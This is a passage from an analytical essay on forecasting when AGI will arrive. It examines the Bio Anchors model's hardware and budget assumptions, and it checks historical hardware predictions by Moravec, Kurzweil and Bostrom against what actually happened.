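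He was surprised that the model still gave 34% with no better hardware, but budgets keep growing and algorithms keep improving in that case. In 2020 Cotra priced computation at about $1 an hour for a chip running at a third of its capacity. With a top speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that comes to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. US output was about $21 trillion, and after 80 years of 3% growth, 1% of it would be about $2.2 trillion. With that budget, a project in 2100 could afford 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 2020 computers. The table repeats this calculation for other caps and compares the results with the 2100 medians above.

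| Total hardware improvement | Largest run in 2100 (FLOP) | Anchors whose median is within reach | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁹ | Lifetime | 34% |
| 864-fold | 2 × 10³² | Also short horizon, genome and medium horizon | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 2 × 10³⁴ | Also long horizon | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold | 2 × 10³⁶ | Also evolution | 78% |

The last row shows Cotra's default as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano read it. That value is several times higher than the millionfold improvement that Barnett's description implies, but a difference of less than tenfold has only a small effect on the result.

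The 66% comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who at first gave 34% as the chance with a 144-fold improvement, when it was the chance with no improvement. This mistake made a further factor of six appear to add 18 percentage points, almost as much as the next four orders of magnitude together, and Luu called the model's results nonsense. Christiano traced the mistake, and Luu corrected it. With the right figures, each extra order of magnitude adds six or seven points throughout the table, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude.

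### How much the cap matters

Christiano also thought nostalgebraist's conclusion was overstated. (He is married to Cotra and said he might be biased.) Raising the probability from 34% to 78% requires changing the hardware assumption by about seven orders of magnitude, which is a very large range for one input. He argued that the real range is narrower, because physics limits how good hardware can get and ordinary extrapolation makes a very early stop unlikely. The uncertainty about training is much larger than the uncertainty about hardware. He added that the cap hardly affects forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years, and that moving the probability over a century from 55% to 78% is "not a huge deal".

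The physical limits on conventional chips provide a check on his point about the range. An H100 that runs for five years at half its capacity performs about 8 × 10²² FLOP. At $33,000 for the chip and its electricity, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, or 24 times Cotra's figure for 2020. (Some of the gain comes from buying the chip instead of renting it, and from leaving out the cost of the rest of the server.) The limits leave room for a further improvement of about 2,200-fold, for a total of roughly 53,000-fold over Cotra's 2020 figure. With that cap, the model would give a probability of about 64% by 2100, based on interpolation between the rows of the table. An error of one standard deviation in the efficiency limit changes this by about five percentage points.

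Christiano is right that the extreme cases are unlikely. The first row has already been ruled out, because hardware has improved since 2020. Cotra's default is well above what conventional chips should be able to reach, so it depends on one of the new technologies succeeding. A realistic cap removes about 14 of the 78 points.

Someone deciding how to prepare for the next 20 years can ignore this, but it matters for an upper bound, which depends on the chance that AGI has not arrived by the chosen date. That chance rises from 22% to 36% with the limit for conventional chips, and to 48% with the 864-fold cap.

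The compute requirement affects early dates more than the hardware cap does. Kokotajlo recalls replacing Cotra's inputs with ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A forecaster who accepts the short-horizon anchor can expect transformative AI soon, whatever happens to chip prices in the 2060s. The cap is decisive only for someone who accepts the long-horizon or evolution anchor, and those are the anchors that make an upper bound believable.

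### Inputs that are themselves uncertain

Bio Anchors uses a probability distribution only for the compute requirement, and single numbers for the rates and caps for prices, budgets and algorithms. Barnett objects that the output therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. Cotra said the single numbers were tentative and showed what happened when she changed them, but people who quote only the median and the 2100 figure leave that out.

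Barnett expected the forecast to become much wider if the model treated these inputs as uncertain. The sensitivity results suggest that the widening alone would change the figure for 2100 only modestly, because each order of magnitude adds about the same probability. If hardware is equally likely to turn out one order better or worse than expected, the two possibilities nearly cancel. The effect is larger at the ends of the distribution. A reader of Barnett's post pointed out that more uncertainty also raises the chance of a very early date, and thought this should make people more confident of AGI by 2030.

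More seriously, the errors are probably not symmetrical. Barnett thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. Prices had been halving about every 3.5 years, and he found it hard to imagine that engineers would suddenly return to a faster pace and sustain it for decades. Recent AI chips have improved faster than he expected, with a doubling time of about 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025. This supports Cotra's rate but not her cap, since faster progress uses up the remaining room for improvement sooner.

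Another reader, who works in the chip industry, used Rock's law, the doubling of factory costs about every four years, to suggest how the fall in prices could slow without reaching any physical limit. The world economy doubles only about every 25 years, so to keep factories at a constant share of it, their cost would have to grow about six times more slowly. If that cost drives progress in chips, a price halving time of 3.5 years would become about 20. Starting in 2020, prices would then halve only four times by 2100, a 16-fold improvement, and the model would give a little over 40%. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, since recent chips have already passed that 16-fold gain, but it shows that a slow enough trend has the same effect as a cap.

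### Slower budgets

Hadshar tested Cotra's model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-term questions. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question corresponding to Cotra's inputs. Their median answers implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years. Cotra used 2.5 years for both. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but the question was about image recognition, where progress is easier than on a transformative task.

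With these inputs and Cotra's compute requirements, the model gives about a 20% chance of arrival by 2050 and 60% by 2100, with a median around 2090. The chance by 2100 ranges from 31% with the superforecasters' most pessimistic inputs to 71% with their most optimistic.

Spending assumptions explain more of the drop from 78% to 60% than hardware assumptions do. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024. If that cost doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach about $18 billion in 2100, two orders of magnitude below the $2.2 trillion in Cotra's model. Each order of magnitude lowers the forecast by six or seven percentage points, so the spending gap accounts for about 12 to 14 of the 18 points.

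Hadshar noted that by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. One team in the tournament admitted that most of its members had used outdated data on chip prices. The 60% is therefore not a good estimate, but the exercise shows that a limit on budgets can weaken the bound as much as a limit on hardware.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. Part of the gap comes from the definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. Their estimate for AGI by 2070 was higher, at 13%, but still well below the model's figure. They evidently doubted that affordable computation would lead to AGI, and changing the model's hardware inputs can't account for that doubt.

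### After the trend stops

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Shulman said he thought hardware trends were evidence for AGI arriving this century, probably in the earlier part, because investment in computation was rising so quickly. He also thought that if Moore's law and similar trends have ended, the inputs to AI will stagnate and the yearly chance of AGI will fall in later years.

Bio Anchors illustrates this. Suppose the price of compute falls at Cotra's rate until the hardware trend reaches a cap. The table gives rough estimates of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050, by 2100, and between those years if it hasn't arrived by 2050.

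| Hardware cap | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2050 to 2100, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's default | 46% | 78% | 59% |
| Conventional chips (53,000-fold) | 45% | 64% | 35% |
| 864-fold | 40% | 52% | 20% |

The caps make little difference by 2050, because prices would not reach the lowest cap until about 2044 or the limit for conventional chips until about 2059. Most of the loss comes later. Cotra's algorithmic savings also run out for every anchor by the mid-2050s. Once hardware stops improving, affordable computation grows only with the budget, at 3% a year, and takes 78 years to increase tenfold.

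A cap on the hardware trend is a serious problem for an upper bound. If compute prices kept falling, a forecaster who wanted more than 78% confidence could choose a later date, but with a cap, moving the date from 2100 to 2150 adds little confidence. Reaching 2060 without AGI would also be evidence that the low anchors were wrong, and the compute required by the high anchors might never become affordable.

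*Slowdown After 2028* applies the same reasoning to the present, with a stall in budgets around 2029 instead of a stall in chips. Both versions imply a high chance of AGI while computation grows quickly and a lower chance in each year after that.

The chance probably falls less than the model predicts, because the model also assumes that algorithms stop improving. In 2080, researchers could still find a method that needs much less computing power.

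### Karnofsky's bounds

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls Bio Anchors a tool for informing forecasts. In his essay on bounding, he contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model describes. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He uses the model to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend.

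| Year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with | What Bio Anchors says about computation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some plausible scenarios |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train networks ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | As many computations as all animals in history |

He reached these numbers partly by judgment. He would be "mildly surprised" to see no transformative AI by 2060. For most subjects, he would translate that into a 60% to 65% chance that it arrives by then, but he lowered this to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

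A cap does not affect the first row, because prices would have fallen about 100-fold by 2036, less than even the 864-fold cap allows. In his view, 2036 could be too early if long-horizon tasks turn out to be necessary, or if 15 years is not enough to assemble the training data and environments.

The second row also holds under a realistic cap. With Cotra's default, a project in 2060 could afford about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, half of the long-horizon median. The limit for conventional chips reduces this only slightly, to about 4 × 10³³. With the 864-fold cap, the project could afford only 6 × 10³¹, which is enough for the medium horizon but more than two orders of magnitude short of the long one. Computation would therefore still be scarce if the hardest tasks need long-horizon training.

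The claim about 2100 is harder to defend. Barnett argued that Karnofsky's prediction of "extremely plentiful compute" this century follows mainly from the assumed fall in prices. He noted that under Cotra's own conservative assumptions, nobody gets close to rerunning evolution by 2100. On conventional chips, the largest affordable run would be about 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10³⁶ that the evolution anchor requires by then.

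Even the default's largest run performs only 2 × 10³⁶ computations, compared with 10⁴¹ for all the animals in history. Cotra closes the gap by assuming that better algorithms will cut the requirement 100,000-fold. An upper bound can't include that reduction because nobody has demonstrated it.

The model supports Karnofsky's probabilities better than it supports this reasoning. With the limit for conventional chips, it gives 64% by 2100, close to his 67%. Even with no hardware improvement, it gives 34%, just inside his range of one in three to nine in ten. But that range is so wide that few results would fall outside it. With a cap, the case for the upper half of the range depends less on plentiful computation and more on his other argument, that 80 years is a long time to find better algorithms and collect training data. He points out that programmable digital computers had existed for less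 than 80 years when he wrote.

Even unlimited computation would not make the model's bound firm, because the model includes Cotra's 10% chance that 2020 methods would never be enough. A forecaster who wants a date by which AGI is 95% likely would therefore also need some confidence in future discoveries.

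## How hardware-based forecasts have fared

Forecasting AGI from a computing trend requires predicting both when enough computation will be affordable and when AGI will follow. Either prediction can be wrong while the other is right. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1970s, so we can now check many of their hardware predictions, but most of their AGI dates are still in the future.

### Moravec's dates

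In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his expectations changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he estimated that a brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times more than the computers AI researchers were using. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could link a million of Intel's new microprocessors and reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. By the end of the decade Moravec no longer expected an Apollo program for AI, and he predicted a supercomputer in about 20 years instead.

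People disagree about when Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and the short history in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) both give the book's forecast as 2010. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano quotes the passage he thinks this reading comes from. In that passage, Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates, with broad error bars. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

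Moravec's later summary also points to a date well after 2010. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that he had predicted in *Mind Children* that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years. His 2010 date seems to have been for a supercomputer, and Yudkowsky seems to have scored a hardware prediction as if it were an AGI prediction.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ operations per second and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. He thought machines would match even the hardest human skills within half a century. The table shows when he expected humanlike performance.

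| Year of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10¹² | Crash program costing billions of dollars | 1988 at the earliest |
| About 1980 | 10¹² | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | About 2038 |

Over 20 years of forecasting, he pushed his predicted date back by 50 years. His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in that time, but more of the delay came from assuming a cheaper machine. He had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine, so the budget he assumed fell from billions of dollars to $1,000. Making up that difference of over six orders of magnitude would take more than 20 years, even if computing power per dollar doubled every year. AI developers now spend billions of dollars on a single system, as he had proposed in the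 1970s.

### Checking his hardware predictions

The 1988 hardware prediction came true early. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10¹³ operations per second.

Moravec's 1998 prediction is roughly on schedule. Grace (2015) compared prices collected by AI Impacts with his graph, which implied about $1 for each billion FLOP/s in 2015. The actual price was about $3. The same conversion from his units to FLOP puts his target for a $1,000 computer at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 an H100 cost $30,000 and ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. The chip is slower at higher precision, and a buyer with only $1,000 couldn't get this performance, but an error this small after 25 years is impressive.

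He was less successful at predicting the shape of the trend. Computing power per dollar was doubling every year in the late 1990s, compared with every two years after the war, and he saw hints that the doubling time would shrink further, but it lengthened instead. His date still held because he had allowed until 2030, which left room for a slowdown he did not expect. In a simple model that he sent to the economist Robin Hanson in 1998, described below, computers that double in speed every year reach the necessary speed in 20 years, or about 2018.

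Moravec's robots fell behind schedule sooner. In 1998 he hoped to equip factory vehicles to navigate unfamiliar areas by about 2000, and to have multipurpose robots by 2010. In 2004 Seegrid was still building the self-navigating vehicles, using computers that he compared to a guppy's brain. He had warned that his schedule was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

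Kurzweil set a much harder target. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he calculated in 2001 that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2023. At the H100's price that year, that speed would have cost about $600,000, so his prediction was too optimistic by a factor of 600, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. If performance per dollar kept improving at the recent rate for AI chips, 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, a $1,000 computer would reach his target about 16 years late.

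According to AI Futures Project, both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kurzweil may still be right about the date, despite a large error in the price of hardware. That error could be offset by a second one, because he assumed that the relevant computer would cost $1,000, while developers are willing to spend millions of times more.

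### Bostrom's supercomputers

In 1998, Bostrom forecast that the fastest supercomputers, regardless of price, would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005. If we count a FLOP as one operation, the record was about 10¹⁶ in 2012 and 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, when Fugaku held it. At a steady growth rate between those years, the record would have passed 10¹⁷ in about 2017.

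From the end of 1997 to 2020, the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the doubling times of 12 and 18 months that Bostrom had used. The forecast held beyond 2012, when his fifteen-year limit for Moore's law ran out. That doesn't make the limit wrong, because he had said that computers might well keep improving at the same rate after 2012, but that the past trend alone wasn't enough reason to expect it.

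Bigger budgets produced some of this growth. A supercomputer that IBM was to deliver in 2000 cost $85 million and ran at 10¹³ operations per second, while Fugaku cost about $1 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, computation per dollar grew about 3,400-fold between the two machines, doubling every 20 months, which is slower than either of Bostrom's rates. In 2000 he proposed measuring the computing power that $100 million can buy. At Fugaku's price per FLOP/s, $100 million bought 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2020 and would have bought 10¹⁷ in about 2022 if the trend had continued. His range was wide enough to be right on this measure too, since it ended two years later.

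He made a weaker claim about AI. His paper outlined "the case for" superhuman AI by about 2033, and in a 2008 postscript he clarified that he thought this was less than 50% likely. He also guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in a computer, which turned out to be wrong. The next table compares the hardware and AGI predictions.

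| Forecast | Hardware prediction | Result | AGI prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Met by 2004 | By 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 | Roughly on schedule | By about 2048 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer, 2015–2024 | Met by 2020 | Under 50% by 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2023 | Missed by a factor of 600 | Late 2020s | Open |

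Famous predictions are not a random sample, so we can't use this record to estimate how often hardware forecasts succeed. It does show that a careful extrapolation of computing power over 15 to 25 years can be accurate to within a few years, even through the end of Dennard scaling. Kurzweil's forecast shows that an error of a factor of almost 1,000 is also possible over that time.

### Enough hardware, but no AGI

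By Moravec's estimate that matching a brain takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, computers have been fast enough since 2005. Part of the delay since then is because AI researchers could not use the first machines that fast. But Bostrom had allowed up to ten years for them to get access, so lack of access can't explain the delay after 2015.

Alternatively, the estimate may have been too low. As supercomputers were passing 10¹⁴ operations per second, the Blue Brain project in Switzerland set out to simulate a small piece of the cortex in much finer detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his own high estimate and 50 times Fugaku's speed. A forecaster can always defend the hardware argument by choosing a more detailed simulation as the target, but then the argument no longer predicts anything. For a fair test,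 the forecaster has to choose the figure before computers reach it.

Shulman and Sandberg's version of the argument gave a firmer deadline: AI would probably follow within two decades of inexpensive brain-speed hardware. Counting from Blue Gene/L in 2005, the deadline passed in 2025, though that machine was hardly inexpensive. Counting from 2022 and the H100, which runs at the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, the deadline is 2042. The choice of starting point moves the deadline by 17 years, so AGI's absence in 2026 counts only weakly against their premise.

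The disagreement about what limits AI is older than these machines. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI had stalled between 1960 and 1990 because its programs ran on computers that stayed at about a million instructions per second, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Hanson pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed fast computers. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, where faster computers would not necessarily help.

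Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend the money on computers for the rest. Moravec answered with the model mentioned above, in which 1,000 researchers get human-level AI in year 20. Firing 990 of them would give each of the other ten 100 times as much computing power and bring the date forward to year 14. He didn't believe ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, so he conceded that labor could become the bottleneck. He still thought that computing power was the bottleneck in practice.

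Both look partly right today. Neural networks succeeded in fields and with methods that use a great deal of computation, as Moravec expected. But the long delay after 2005 is hard to explain if only hardware was missing. People also had to discover how to train large networks, and to assemble the text to train them on.

### Platt's law

In his dialogue, Yudkowsky cites a rule named after the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Vinge referred to the rule in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suggests that forecasters choose such dates because thirty years sounds reasonable to people, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will tend to produce that figure.

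In his 2022 post on *Bio Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that Platt's law, which says that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, isn't exact. He counted 22 years between forecast and predicted arrival for both Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001. His count for Moravec uses the disputed 2010 date, whereas Moravec's own summary gives 40 years. Vinge's headline figure was exactly thirty, but he knew about Platt's law when he chose it. Yudkowsky suspects that the figure was a joke and prefers another line from Vinge's speech, in which Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

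In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character replies that the same method, used in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. A later criticism of Cotra's inputs casts some doubt on that reply. Cotra used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves to estimate that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, argues that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

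If he is right, the forecast would move later each time someone repeated it. A forecaster in 2000 would have started with the same requirement but counted 20 more years of algorithmic progress before any given date than a forecaster in 2020. Because the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it would be 2.4 orders of magnitude lower at that date. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, that difference amounts to about seven years, so the forecast made in 2000 would have given a date in the mid-2040s. A seven-year slip is a real flaw, but Platt's law predicts a slip of 20 years over the same period.

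Recent forecasts have brought the date of AGI closer instead of keeping it thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast went from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, which cut the remaining wait from 30 years to 18. The thirty-year pattern was never strong evidence against a forecasting method, since even a sound method must give a date thirty years away in some year.

### The inputs to Bio Anchors after six years

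Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* returned to the subject in 2026, when there were data to compare with Cotra's inputs. It also discusses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which added the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Davidson's model takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

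John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Citing this comparison, Alexander reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer, and they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI was 2030.

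The expected figure of 3.6 may be a slip, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computation. Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to less. Spending grows 1.36-fold a year between 2025 and 2040, computation per dollar 1.32-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold, for a total of about 2.3. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 to AGI as twelve orders of magnitude, which allows a rough check:

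| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to gain 12 orders of magnitude (years) | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 33 | 2053 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The 2.3-fold rate reproduces the original median almost exactly. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the difference between 2.3 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude, and about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. Both comparisons support Alexander's main conclusion that most of the error came from this one input, which Cotra had said she spent the least time on.

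The corrected date depends on the same uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments, effective compute would have grown less than sixfold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take until about 2036. The calculation also assumes that spending keeps growing as fast as it did from 2020 to 2025, which it can't do for much longer.

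A more basic problem is that nobody has observed AGI. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because most forecasters now expect earlier dates, so he is judging one forecast by other forecasts. The comparison of growth rates uses real data and shows that Cotra's inputs were wrong, but it doesn't show whether twelve orders of magnitude is the right distance to AGI.

Alexander thinks the distance has held up fairly well. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. When he wrote, the best systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Since they still weren't AGI, he rules out Cotra's shortest horizon. He also doubts that AGI needs to learn from years-long tasks, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones. That leaves the middle of her range, and he says using only that part would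 barely change the result.

Critics replied that a method isn't sound just because its high and low guesses cancel out. If the process that produced the extreme anchors had nothing to do with how AI develops, they see no reason to trust it for the middle. This objection seems fair for a central estimate, because a reasonable date could be luck, and Alexander admits he finds it hard to tell.

Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether new discoveries have made the calculation obsolete, as Yudkowsky warned they would. Alexander says they have not, and that progress has mostly followed the measured trends, though he notes that task length has risen faster since about 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering. His critics consider this the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it improved AI without the usual increase in training.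 The two sides disagree partly about how large a change must be to count. Either way, Cotra's model could not have predicted the gain, because it had no input for computation spent on answers.

The mistakes in Bio Anchors made its forecast too late, not too early. The data since 2020 therefore give no reason to move Cotra's 80% date of about 2100 later if it is used as an upper bound.

### Using hardware costs to argue for a late date

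Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used hardware costs to argue against AGI arriving soon in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. They gave the lowest chance, 16%, to the cost of running an AGI falling below $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work.

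"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" depends less on hardware than it appears. If we raise its 16% estimate for sufficiently cheap computing to certainty, the overall probability rises only to 2.5%. The remaining doubt is about algorithms, learning speed, robots, the supply of chips and power, and disruptions such as wars. The forecast also sets a demanding target, because the AI must do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. If a laboratory built a system that met the definition of AGI but cost $1,000 an hour to run, the forecast could still be right. The deadline is 17 years away, so we can't score the forecast yet.

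### Where forecasts stand in 2026

Forecasters who follow AI development closely have moved to earlier dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the range of current discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes later dates to people who expect today's methods to fail. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The project defines this milestone on the way to AGI as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AGI itself could take longer.

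Broader surveys still give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent considered 80% likely, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The survey required AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Different definitions of AGI therefore explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the experts' 2050, but they can't explain all of it.

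The two groups depend on the hardware trend to different degrees. If AGI arrives by about 2030, it will come before conventional chips reach their efficiency limit, which would happen between 2038 and 2043 at recent rates of improvement. Larger budgets, better algorithms and a few more years of ordinary chip improvement would have been enough to produce it. Alexander expects this outcome, and concludes that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much". The upper bound that assumes a century of falling computing prices would then be correct but of no practical use, and we would never learn whether prices could have fallen for that long.

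Price projections for the years after AGI would also lose their basis. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in about 2004 why computing should keep improving at the same pace for decades after machines can do the research themselves. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found this hard to believe, because human researchers had produced the past trend, and researchers who think thousands of times faster would presumably produce a different one. His objection seems right, though factories and power plants would still take time to build.

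If AGI has not arrived by the mid-2030s, the hardware trend will matter much more, because spending will probably have stopped multiplying by then. With prices and algorithms improving at recent rates, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of more than tenfold, and more slowly still once chips approach their limits. People who expect AGI around 2050 therefore can't count on compute growing as fast as it did in the early 2020s.
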